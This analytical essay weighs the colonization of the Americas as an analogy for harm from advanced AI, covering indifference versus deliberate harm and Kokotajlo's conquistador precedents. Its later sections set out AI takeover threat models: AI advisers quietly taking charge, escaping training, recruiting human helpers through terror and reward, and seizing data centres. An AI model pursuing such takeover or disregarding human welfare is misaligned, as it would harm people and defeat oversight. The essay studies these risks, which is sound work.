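# The European colonization of the Americas as an analogy for unintended harm from advanced AI

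## The comparison and the history behind it

The European colonization of the Americas began with Christopher Columbus's first voyage in 1492. Over the next four centuries, European states and the countries that succeeded them took control of nearly all of two continents, whose peoples had lived almost entirely apart from the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often compare this history to a possible future in which humans share the world with AI systems far more capable than themselves, and so are in roughly the position of Indigenous Americans when Europeans arrived. Some add that the worst harm after 1492 came from ignorance or indifference rather than hatred, so an AI system could cause similar harm without hating anyone.

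### From aliens to machines

The best-known version of the comparison is about aliens, not AI. In April 2010 the British physicist Stephen Hawking said in a Discovery Channel documentary that a visit by aliens would go much as Columbus's landing had, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking: Alien Contact Could Be Risky*, reported the remark for ABC News, along with Hawking's description of the visitors as nomads "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they can reach" and perhaps able to harvest the energy of a whole star. Time's *Cryptids* explained that the aliens would have used up their own planet's resources and would take what they needed from ours. Hawking made the comparison again in a 2016 documentary, as Greshko (2018) noted in *Stephen Hawking's Most Provocative Moments, From Evil Aliens to Black Hole Wagers*.

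Hawking began warning about AI in 2014, at first without mentioning Columbus. He co-wrote an opinion piece in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four wrote that if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humans would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how humans were treating AI. Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

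Other writers then put the two warnings together. In Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014), Mike McRae quoted the Columbus remark beside the BBC interview and doubted both. He accepted that engineers might design a machine mind to act against humanity's interests, but saw no reason to expect one to become malevolent on its own. In *Intelligent Machines* (2015), the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote that taking both warnings seriously would mean that humans should neither search for advanced civilizations nor try to build superior machines.

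A reply Hawking gave in October 2015 answers McRae's objection. A teacher had asked on Reddit how to talk to students about AI, and Hawking said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". The Future of Life Institute reproduced his reply. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done, would be very good at reaching its goals. If those goals differed from ours, we would be in trouble. Hawking gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

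The aliens in the 2010 story come to take what humans have. The dam builder's story is different because he wants electricity and doesn't think about the ants. People now use the colonization of the Americas to illustrate both stories, which causes much of the argument over the comparison.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they compared humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call the comparison striking but inadequate. In their view, a vastly superior intelligence might not fight humans at all, and would relate to them more as humans relate to ants. Soares holds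 much the same view of AI's attitude to humans. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs do not care about people and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The two sides largely agree about AI, but they seem to disagree about whether the conquest of Mexico is a good illustration of indifference, which is partly a question about the history of the conquest.

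### Four centuries in outline

Columbus reached the Bahamas in October 1492 and left about forty men on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. The next year he returned with seventeen ships and more than a thousand settlers. The Spaniards put the island's inhabitants, the Taíno, to work digging for gold and farming. They did this increasingly under the encomienda, a grant that gave a colonist the right to labour or tribute from a named Indigenous community. Between 1508 and 1511 the Spaniards moved on to Puerto Rico, Jamaica and Cuba.

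Cuba became the base for the invasion of the mainland. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in 1519. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1520, and in August 1521 the Spaniards and a far larger army of Indigenous allies took the city. Francisco Pizarro entered the highlands of Peru in 1532 and seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa that November. An independent Inca court held out in the forests of Vilcabamba for another forty years.

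North of Mexico, colonization went more slowly. English settlers founded Jamestown, in Virginia, in 1607 and Plymouth, in what is now Massachusetts, in 1620. The French founded Quebec in 1608. French traders mainly wanted furs, and they needed Indigenous hunters and allies to get them. Most English colonists wanted farmland and needed the people already living on it to leave. Historians call this settler colonialism, in which newcomers come to stay and take the land rather than rule or tax the people who live there. The United States continued it after independence. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 led to the expulsion of the peoples living east of the Mississippi, and in 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee and sent them west on a journey that killed thousands. The wars on the plains are usually said to have ended with the massacre at Wounded Knee, in South Dakota, in 1890.

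By most modern estimates, the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by roughly 90 percent within about a century and a half through deaths, fewer births and flight. Scholars disagree widely about how large it was to begin with.

Anyone who compares AI to "the colonization of the Americas" therefore has several very different histories to choose from. The fall of Tenochtitlan took two years and involved people who had never heard of each other before. The removal of the Cherokee came after generations of contact. By then the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, had won a case in the US Supreme Court, and knew exactly what the other side wanted, but none of this prevented their removal. Mexico is the relevant case if the danger from AI lies in surprise, but Georgia in the 1830s is much closer if the danger is a steady loss of bargaining power to a party whose aims are known.

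### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a known case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less known one, the target. Here the source is the Americas after 1492 and the target is humans living alongside advanced AI. Written out, it goes like this:

1. In the source, certain features were present and a certain outcome followed.
2. The target shares those features.
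3. So the target will probably have a similar outcome.

An argument from analogy depends on the two cases sharing the features that produced the outcome in the first. If the second case lacks one of those features, the argument fails, however many other striking resemblances there are.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu objected to Hawking's original remark, pointing out that aliens might be thoroughly different from us. Hawking's evidence was human behaviour, so it applies to aliens only to the extent that they share whatever made Columbus's successors behave as they did.

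Disease further complicates the comparison with AI. Indigenous Americans had no previous contact with smallpox or measles and so had almost no immunity to them. Historians call outbreaks in such populations virgin-soil epidemics. If this lack of immunity caused most of the deaths, the death toll is weak evidence about the harm AI might cause, because AI systems do not inherently carry viruses.

I think the natural reply for a defender of the comparison is to describe the cause more abstractly. Smallpox was one instance of newcomers bringing something whose effects neither side understood, and advanced AI might well do that. But a more abstract description fits more cases, and the outcomes of those cases vary more. Horses also came with the Spaniards, and nobody foresaw their effects either, but on the Great Plains they made the Comanche and the Lakota richer and much more powerful for a time.

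Humans also design, train and test AI systems before release, whereas the Taíno played no part in making the Spaniards. Whether that difference matters depends on how well the training and testing work, which the analogy cannot show.

No historical case has a special claim to be the right comparison, either. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, warns that historical analogies are informative but "risk mistaken parallels", especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, since a bomb cannot copy or improve itself. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while the ancestors of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Both observations are true, and choosing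 between them requires a causal argument about which resemblance affects the outcome, at which point the analogy is no longer needed.

The colonization of the Americas is also a single case, so it can show that a certain kind of disaster is possible but not how likely it is. Estimating the likelihood requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases to compare with the new one. That set would have to include the meetings between strong and weak peoples that went better. Ian O'Neill, a Discovery News producer whom Heussner interviewed about Hawking's aliens, put the chance of meeting a friendly race at 50 percent, but there is no reference class to base that number on.

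### Three kinds of harm and a test for telling them apart

"They didn't mean it" can cover very different conduct, so it helps to separate three kinds of harm.

*Unwitting harm* is harm that the agent neither intends nor foresees. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably smallpox, spread through the Inca empire and killed a great many people, perhaps including the emperor Huayna Capac. The disease had travelled ahead of the Spaniards, arriving years before Pizarro's invasion, and nobody in the sixteenth century knew what caused it.

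*Harm through disregard*, or "indifference" as used here, is harm that the agent foresees, or could foresee, and accepts because the victims count for little in its aims. From the 1570s the viceroy of Peru, Francisco de Toledo, drafted more than thirteen thousand Andean men a year to work the silver mines of Potosí. Priests and officials reported the accidents, lung disease and mercury poisoning for generations, but the Spanish crown kept the draft going almost to the end of its rule. The crown did not want the miners to die, since it needed their labor, but it wanted the silver more than it wanted them to be safe.

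*Deliberate harm* is harm that an agent aims at, either as an end or as a means. In May 1637, English colonists and their Indigenous allies surrounded a fortified Pequot village on the Mystic River in Connecticut. The English set it on fire and shot people who ran out. Several hundred died, many of them women and children.

Deliberate harm does not require hatred. A commander may burn one village to make the next surrender, without feeling anything in particular about either. Writers on AI tend to call any harm a machine might do without malice "indifference", even when the harm is deliberate. In the story that Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book, as Kraus summarizes it, an AI system starts a pandemic on its way to power and later covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The pandemic is deliberate harm because it is a means to an end, while the solar panels do harm through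 disregard, though the machine's feelings, if it has any, are the same in both cases.

We can sort most cases by asking whether the harm would have happened if the newcomers had wished the inhabitants well. At Mystic it plainly would not have. At Potosí it would have been far smaller, because a viceroy who cared about Andean villagers would have paid volunteers, made the work safer or left more of the silver in the mountain. The epidemic in the Inca empire very likely would have happened anyway, because well-meaning visitors would have carried the same virus. Something similar happened in the 1630s among the Wendat, or Huron, near the Great Lakes, where French Jesuits had gone to live as missionaries. Epidemics killed about half the Wendat within a few years, though it is hard to say how much of the infection came through the missionaries and how much through trade.

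One difficulty with the test is that an epidemic can be unavoidable even when many of the deaths in it are not. Sick people who have food, water and someone to nurse them survive more often than those who have been driven from their fields or put to forced labour. The test therefore has to cover the deaths as well as the arrival of the disease.

The other difficulty is defining what it means to wish someone well. Diego de Landa, a Franciscan friar in Yucatán, burned Maya books in 1562 because he believed this would help save Maya souls. He wished the Maya well in the sense that he wanted what he thought was good for them, but not in the stricter sense of caring about what they themselves valued. The stricter sense is more useful, but Landa's case is still relevant to AI because a system might vigorously pursue human welfare while having the wrong idea of what it is.

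Whether better intentions would have prevented most of the harm in the Americas also affects what one would do about AI. If they would have, the lesson is to fix misalignment, the gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. If much of the harm would have happened anyway, fixing misalignment is not enough, and a well-meaning system could still do great damage through effects that nobody had thought to look for.

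### Two claims and five positions

People use the comparison to support two separate claims, that a stronger party can take over and that it does harm without meaning to. Neither implies the other. Unintended harm can occur without conquest, as it did between 1616 and 1619, when an epidemic killed most of the people along parts of the New England coast after contact with European fishermen and traders. And a party that takes over might, in principle, treat its subjects well.

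The two claims also need different evidence, and the evidence for one can count against the other. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, takes the campaigns of Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for a takeover by AI. The campaigns suit that purpose, but both men set out to conquer, so they are poor evidence that the harm was unintended. Anyone who uses the conquistadors to argue that AI could take over, and smallpox to argue that the harm would be unintended, needs to explain why AI should resemble both.

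Five positions on the comparison have grown out of this:

- Some writers hold that the Americas show how a stronger party can do enormous harm without hostility, so a superintelligence would not need to hate humans to destroy them.
- Others, following Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, care mainly about power, and hold that a small force can take over much larger societies without "god-like" advantages.
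- Against the picture of innocent harm, critics reply that colonists and their governments knew what they were doing to Indigenous people and chose to go on.
- A different group of critics objects to the target and not to the history: AI systems are things that people build and train, and they lack the hunger for land and wealth that drove colonizing peoples.
- And for those who share the outlook of *Decolonial AI* (2020), the comparison gives the parts to the wrong actors, because colonial relations of power between human beings already run through AI, and talk of humanity as one threatened people hides who holds that power and who lives under it.

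## The case that the Americas show harm without hostility

The historical evidence for this view comes largely from Alfred Crosby, an American historian who thought his colleagues paid too much attention to soldiers and statesmen and too little to germs, plants and animals. In *The Columbian Exchange* (1972), Crosby argued that the most important effects of Columbus's voyages were biological. Ships carried smallpox, measles, wheat, cattle and pigs to the Americas and brought back maize, potatoes and perhaps syphilis. Nobody planned the exchange as a whole, and the people involved understood very little of what they were doing.

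### Disease without a plan

In a 1976 *William and Mary Quarterly* article on virgin-soil epidemics, Crosby attributed much of the death toll to nearly everyone falling ill at once, including the young adults who would normally have fetched water, cooked and nursed the sick. He found little evidence that Indigenous Americans were genetically weaker than Europeans. His evidence included two modern measles outbreaks in places that no army was attacking. When measles reached the Inuit and First Nations people of Ungava Bay, in northern Quebec, in 1952, about 99 percent of them fell ill and 7 percent died, although some had modern medical care. In 1954, measles in the Xingu region of Brazil killed 26.8 percent of the patients who went without modern treatment and 9.6 percent of those who had it.

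Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) brought this history to far more readers and attributed the almost entirely one-way spread of deadly diseases to livestock. By Diamond's count, people had domesticated fourteen species of large mammal, thirteen of them from Eurasia and North Africa. Eurasian farmers lived for thousands of years in crowded settlements beside their herds, and Diamond argued that smallpox, measles and influenza all began as animal infections. Later genetic research points to rodents rather than cattle as the source of smallpox, but the imbalance in disease between the continents remains. Diamond argued that Europeans owed their advantage to geography rather than merit, and that disease caused most of the deaths. He thought it might have killed as much as 95 percent of the pre-Columbian population, though the historian David Jones, among others, thinks such accounts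 overstate the role of missing immunity and understate that of colonial conditions.

Smallpox could spread ahead of the Europeans who brought it because infected people feel healthy for about twelve days and can travel far before the fever starts. People who fled an outbreak therefore often took it with them. An epidemic that began in Mexico City in 1779, which Elizabeth Fenn traces in *Pox Americana* (2001), spread north to New Mexico and then along Indigenous trade routes, where horses had made travel faster, until it reached Hudson Bay. In 1792 the British navigator George Vancouver found deserted villages and scattered human bones around Puget Sound. Very few Europeans had visited that coast, so many of the dead had probably never seen one, let alone fought one.

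### Animals, weeds and clam banks

In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), Crosby argued that Europeans did so well in temperate places such as eastern North America and the Argentine pampas because they brought what he called a "portmanteau biota", a set of organisms that had long lived together and helped one another to spread. Cattle and pigs trampled and ate native plants that had evolved with little heavy grazing. Old World weeds such as white clover and dandelion tolerated hooves, so they took over the bare ground and fed more cattle.

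Pigs multiplied with almost no human help. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas traced all the pigs in the Spanish Indies to eight that Columbus had picked up in the Canary Islands in 1493. On Hispaniola the Spaniards' animals soon ran wild and got into the unfenced gardens where the Taíno grew cassava. Elinor Melville argued in *A Plague of Sheep* (1994) that sheep had turned irrigated farmland in the Mezquital valley, north of Mexico City, into thorn scrub by about 1600, though other scholars find less damage. Losing crops and pasture killed people more slowly than smallpox did, but it left them hungry and less able to recover from epidemics.

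In 1642 the Narragansett leader Miantonomi described the process to the Montaukett of Long Island. He told them that the English cut down the grass and the trees, and that "their hogs spoil our clam banks, and we shall all be starved". Most of the farmers who owned the hogs wanted pork and didn't think about the clams. But the colonists knew their livestock caused damage, because Indigenous farmers had been complaining about it for years and colonial courts sometimes ordered the owners to pay for it. The harm had begun unwittingly and now continued through disregard, though the hogs' behavior and the farmers' aims had not changed.

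This is the part of the history that comes closest to the argument about AI.

### Resources and side effects

A very capable AI system would have a reason to acquire more energy, matter, land and computing power, because they make almost any goal easier to reach. Humans need much of the same energy, matter and land to stay alive. Unless the system gave some weight to human lives, it would have no reason to stop before taking so much that people died.

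Yudkowsky (2008) gave the argument its best-known wording in a chapter of the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate anyone. Defenders reply that the argument does not assume a lust for power.

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms, saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever else the system could have made from the same resources. Caplan thought that AIs not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is, humans included. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously un-nice, but only because governments would build them that way on purpose, and un-nice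 governments already exist. A defender of the comparison can accept Caplan's remark about humans, because the history of the Americas shows what happened when Europeans who were not automatically nice met people who could not stop them.

By 2016, people who worried about superintelligence usually stressed indifference. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, told policy makers that the risks of AI come from "indifference, not malevolence", and compared them to the way people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without anyone wanting the species gone. The hunters did mean to kill each mink, and were indifferent only to the combined effect.

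MIRI's *The problem* (2025), an introduction from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether an AI that humans design and train would leave them out of its goals. Most ways of piling up bricks do not make a house, but bricklayers build houses because they don't pile bricks at random. The argument therefore depends on how well developers can choose a system's goals.

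Soares thinks they can't with current methods. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) argued to him that newer models clearly behave better than older ones. Soares replied with an analogy to evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sugary and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily until they could make Oreos. An observer of early humans could not have told whether they wanted health or sweetness, because both would have produced much the same diet. Likewise, he argued, a model would behave well in training whether it cared about people or about something else that happened to overlap with that. He puts more weight on the odd cases, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can state that they shouldn't.

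Plymouth's peace with the Wampanoag is a rough parallel. The colonists made it in 1621, when they were few and hungry, and it lasted about fifty years. The peace was poor evidence of how the colonists would behave once there were many of them.

### How AI writers use the conquest

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to the Aztecs because they expect a superintelligence to attack with technology that nobody thought possible: "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." Transformer's *Book Review* quotes the passage to explain why it is futile to predict how such a system would kill us. According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the same chapter of the book has a thought experiment about teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. An Aztec warrior who had never seen a gun could not have guessed what it did, whatever the Spaniards felt about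 the Aztecs.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on the argument about resources to argue that an AI could harm humans through indifference. In a review, Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, breaks the book's case into three claims: a superintelligence would have goals that nobody intended, it could best reach those goals without thriving humans around, and it would be able to get its way. Adler writes that humans might be in the way because they use up resources the system needs and because they might train a rival. Only the loss of resources fits the phrase "side effect". A system that kills people so that they cannot build a competitor is harming them deliberately, much as the English did at Mystic. The power plants at the end of the book's story are a purer case of a side effect, since they multiply until the Earth is too hot for humans and the oceans boil away as coolant.

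In 2026, the economist James Miller published a catalogue of precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. He classifies Cortés and Pizarro as examples of power rather than indifference, and says Cortés won through alliances and deliberate, carefully measured terror. The British settlement of Australia is a better example of harm without hostility. The settlers wanted land, and in taking it they treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible.

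Miller's clearest case of harm without hostility is that of cyanobacteria, which began to release oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis more than two billion years ago and poisoned much of the life that had evolved without it. Bacteria have no malice, but they also have no foresight, so they are a poor guide to what an agent does when it can see the harm to others. Miller also chose cases that went badly, so a long list of them is not evidence that such encounters usually do.

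### How much land to take

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the general mechanism, in which a system that optimizes some quantities and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. The following example uses illustrative numbers.

A newcomer arrives in a territory of 100 plots of land and converts some number *x* of them to its own use. It takes the best plots first, so each is worth a little less than the one before, and any plot after the 80th would take more work than it is worth. The newcomer's total gain is 80*x* − *x*²/2. The inhabitants lose little from the first few plots and more from each further one, and their total loss is 5*x*². The newcomer gives their loss a weight *w* and picks the *x* that maximizes its gain minus *w* times their loss, which is *x* = 80/(1 + 10*w*).

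| Weight on the inhabitants' loss | Plots converted | Newcomer's gain | Inhabitants' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 3,174 | 26,446 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 7 | 555 | 264 |

A newcomer that gives no weight to the inhabitants' losses takes all the land it can use and leaves them only the 20 plots it has no use for. If it weighs their losses one-tenth as heavily as its own gains, it takes half as much land, which reduces its gain by a quarter and their loss by three-quarters. A weight of one-hundredth makes little difference.

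That last result depends on how badly the newcomer needs this particular land. Suppose equally good land is available elsewhere, and taking the inhabitants' plots saves the newcomer only one unit of effort per plot. A newcomer with a weight of one hundredth now stops at 10 plots, but one with a weight of zero still takes all 80, because each plot saves it some effort.

Much of the dispute about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone concerns these two cases. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that a little affection can be enough for survival, since horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people like having them around. But he doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI like having humans around. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the chance of an AI takeover involving billions of deaths was more like 50 percent than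 99 percent. He wanted Soares to quantify how much an AI would gain by killing people, because if the gain is tiny, a tiny preference for leaving them alone could outweigh it.

In the usual example, an AI that harvested the Sun's light would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share, which is less than a billionth of the total. Christiano's argument that the AI would therefore spare us is sound if it cares about us even slightly. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a negligible part of his fortune, and this reply is sound if the AI doesn't care about us at all.

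Yudkowsky and Soares also reply, in their book's online supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI could care a little and still care about the wrong thing. It might preserve humans after editing them to suit its own tastes, grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction, or decide that all living things count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. In the land example, the newcomer would be giving weight to a loss it had misunderstood. Spanish missionaries did something like this when they gathered scattered families into mission villages for the good of their souls, because infections spread more easily in the crowded villages.

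Critics find this too pessimistic. The Transformer review points out that humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A reader replied below the review that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species. Humans seem to care about monkeys, but too little to save many of their forests.

### What kind visitors would have carried

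The same example can include disease. Suppose the newcomer unknowingly infects the inhabitants on arrival, and they lose 50,000 units before it has converted any plots. If it gives their loss no weight, they lose 82,000 units in all. If it cares about them as much as about itself, it takes only 7 plots and they lose 50,264. Caring about them prevents nearly all of the harm from losing land, but none of the harm from infection.

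Knowing about the infection would change a newcomer's decision only if it cared enough about the harm. A newcomer that knew, and gave the harm a weight of a tenth, would stay at home, because the weighted harm of 5,000 units is more than it could gain by coming. With a weight of a hundredth, it would come anyway.

A case close to harm without hostility occurred in the winter of 1781–82, when the smallpox epidemic from Mexico reached Cumberland House, a Hudson's Bay Company post in what is now Saskatchewan. The company depended on Cree hunters for its furs and wanted them alive. William Tomison, who ran the post, and his men took in the sick, fed them and buried the dead, but most of those they tried to help died.

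A Brazilian case from the 1970s is more striking, because by then everyone involved knew about germs. The government was building a road through the land of the Panará, an isolated people of the southern Amazon. The brothers Orlando and Cláudio Villas-Bôas, who had spent decades defending Indigenous peoples, made contact in 1973 to protect the Panará from what the road would bring. Influenza and other diseases followed, and two years later only 79 of several hundred Panará were left. The road crews also brought infection, so nobody can tell how many would have lived if the brothers had stayed away. In 1987 Brazil's Indigenous agency stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples and began trying to keep outsiders away from them, because officials had learned what contact did.

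The epidemics and the hogs support different arguments about AI. The hogs illustrate the side-effect argument, in which an agent could see the harm but doesn't count it, so giving the victims more weight would prevent most of it. Smallpox illustrates harm that even a caring agent causes, because it doesn't know what it is carrying. Eden conflates the two by applying "indifference" to a well-meaning AI that doesn't know what humans value. Diego de Landa was ignorant in this way when he burned the Maya books, but he was far from indifferent.

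Writers who merge the two arguments weaken both. If they use the American death toll to measure how much harm indifference can do, critics can reply that AI systems don't carry viruses. That reply may then seem to refute the argument about land and energy too, even though that argument doesn't depend on disease.

The smallpox analogy and the side-effect argument also rest on opposite assumptions about what the stronger party knows. Europeans spread smallpox without understanding it, whereas the side-effect argument concerns a system that understands the world far better than we do and would presumably know that boiling the oceans would kill people. Similar ignorance is easier to imagine in weaker systems that millions of people adopt before anyone, including the developers, understands their effects. Someone who fears that kind of harm has reason to introduce new systems slowly and watch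 what they do.

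## The case that a small force with modest advantages can take over

Introducing AI systems slowly helps only if people can still stop the ones that turn out badly. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), first published by the research group AI Impacts, is about how much power an AI would need to keep people from stopping it. Kokotajlo argued that someone could take over the world without having more power than the rest of the world combined. Some of those who disagreed pointed out that China can do far more than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would presumably have to be enormously more capable than any person before it could. Kokotajlo thought they misunderstood conquest, and he used three campaigns to show why.

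### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés had left Cuba without the governor's permission, so he sent one ship to Spain to plead his case with the king. He scuttled the others to stop his men from turning back, then marched inland. In September he fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people who had held off the Aztecs for decades, and then allied with them. He entered Tenochtitlan in November as a guest of the emperor, Moctezuma, and later took him prisoner.

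In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast with a force about twice the size of Cortés's and orders to arrest him. Cortés left some of his men in the capital, Tenochtitlan, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and took over his army. Meanwhile the men he had left behind had massacred warriors dancing at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés fought his way back in to join them. Moctezuma died during the uprising, and at the end of June the Spaniards broke out by night along the causeways, losing between four and six hundred men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small ships for fighting on the lake and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. The city held out until August.

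Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca highlands in 1532 with 168 men, against an empire much larger than the Aztec one. Its ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war that followed a devastating epidemic. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, and Atahualpa went to meet him at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square, opened fire, charged and seized him. Atahualpa's army was camped nearby but did not attack. Pizarro issued orders through his prisoner for about eight months, collected a huge ransom in gold and silver, and killed him anyway. He then took Cuzco, the Inca capital, with the help of Atahualpa's enemies, and installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler. In 1536 Manco rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

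Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade by capturing its most important ports, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He took Goa, in India, in 1510 and Malacca, a rich trading city on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511. Unlike the Aztecs and the Incas, his opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. He was not helped by an epidemic, but he did have local allies, including Timoji, a Hindu sea captain who urged him to attack Goa.

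### Technology, practice and four lessons

Kokotajlo credits technology with much, but not all, of this. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and the Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder ran short. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico.

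He suggests they would have lacked practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century. Both had learned which promises they could break, which outrages people would put up with, and how to recruit one side of a quarrel against the other. Atahualpa apparently didn't imagine that 168 men would try to kidnap him.

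Kokotajlo later added Japan as an example of a country without that handicap. When an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to force open its ports, the Japanese government already knew about the expedition from the Dutch, and the shogun stayed well away from the visitors. Japan then modernized and kept its independence. Kokotajlo doesn't rely heavily on the example, since the fact that Perry's government wanted much less than Cortés did may explain the outcome better.

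The four lessons he draws for AI each concern a handicap that did not prevent conquest:

- The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources and relied on other people's soldiers. So instead of humans fighting robots, Kokotajlo pictures humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge and use the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.
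- Their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not by much. An AI might need no new weapons at all, only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda.
- They knew very little when they started. Cortés set out on rumours of a rich empire and learned as he went, and an AI that had broken out of its training environment might do the same.
- They fought among themselves. Cortés attacked Narváez, Pizarro's men had a civil war, and Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a rival commander. AIs that competed fiercely with one another might therefore still conquer the world.

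His conclusion is modest. In mildly favourable circumstances, he writes, takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

In an essay on Cortés, James Miller puts more emphasis on the infighting. Miller thinks the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and that a more patient man would have waited until Spain was stronger in the region, but someone else would then have conquered Mexico. Miller expects the same pressure on AIs that compete with one another. A group of them might attack early, despite poor odds, because a rival group would otherwise seize the data centres. Unless it were strong enough to win alone, the group would also need human helpers, and might get them as Cortés did, by terrorizing those who resisted and rewarding those who joined.

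In Miller's version, humans might well defeat the first AIs that try to take over. This depends on several groups of AIs having different aims, with some expecting to fall behind, and on no single system suddenly pulling far ahead. Defeating the first attempt may not keep humans safe for long. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in June 1520, and he returned less than a year later.

### How much did smallpox do?

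Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, objected in 2020 that Kokotajlo had nearly left out the main cause of the conquests. Barnett argued that Old World diseases wrecked the American empires and the Spaniards took over what remained. He added that many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and the Incas, but Africans had long been exposed to Old World diseases, and Europeans conquered most of them only in the late nineteenth century. If disease was decisive in the Americas, the lesson for AI would be to worry about engineered pandemics, and the conquests would be weak evidence of what slightly better strategy can do.

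Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque. He also argued that if 500 Spaniards faced about five million people, or 10,000 each, and disease killed 90 percent of those people, each Spaniard would still face 1,000, and the Spanish victory would still need explaining. At worst, he thought, he would have to say that a small force can take over a region 1,000 times its size in times of chaos, which are common.

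Barnett thought this was wrong about what losing nine people in ten does to a society. The survivors are ill, nursing the sick, or hungry because nobody has brought in the harvest, and they no longer know whose orders to follow. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if nine-tenths of the Spaniards had just died. Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought the Incas would still have lacked the technology and experience.

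Kokotajlo and Barnett disagree about how fast a society's power falls as its people die. One way to model this is to treat power as proportional to population raised to some exponent. Kokotajlo's arithmetic uses an exponent of 1, so a tenth of the people have a tenth of the power. With an exponent of 3, they have only a thousandth of the power, which is roughly how a reader who summarized the exchange understood Barnett's view. The table starts from a ratio of 10,000 to 1 and gives the remaining ratio of power under each assumption.

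| Share of people who die | Ratio if power falls in step with population | Ratio if power falls with its cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 40 percent | 6,000 to 1 | 2,160 to 1 |
| 50 percent | 5,000 to 1 | 1,250 to 1 |
| 90 percent | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

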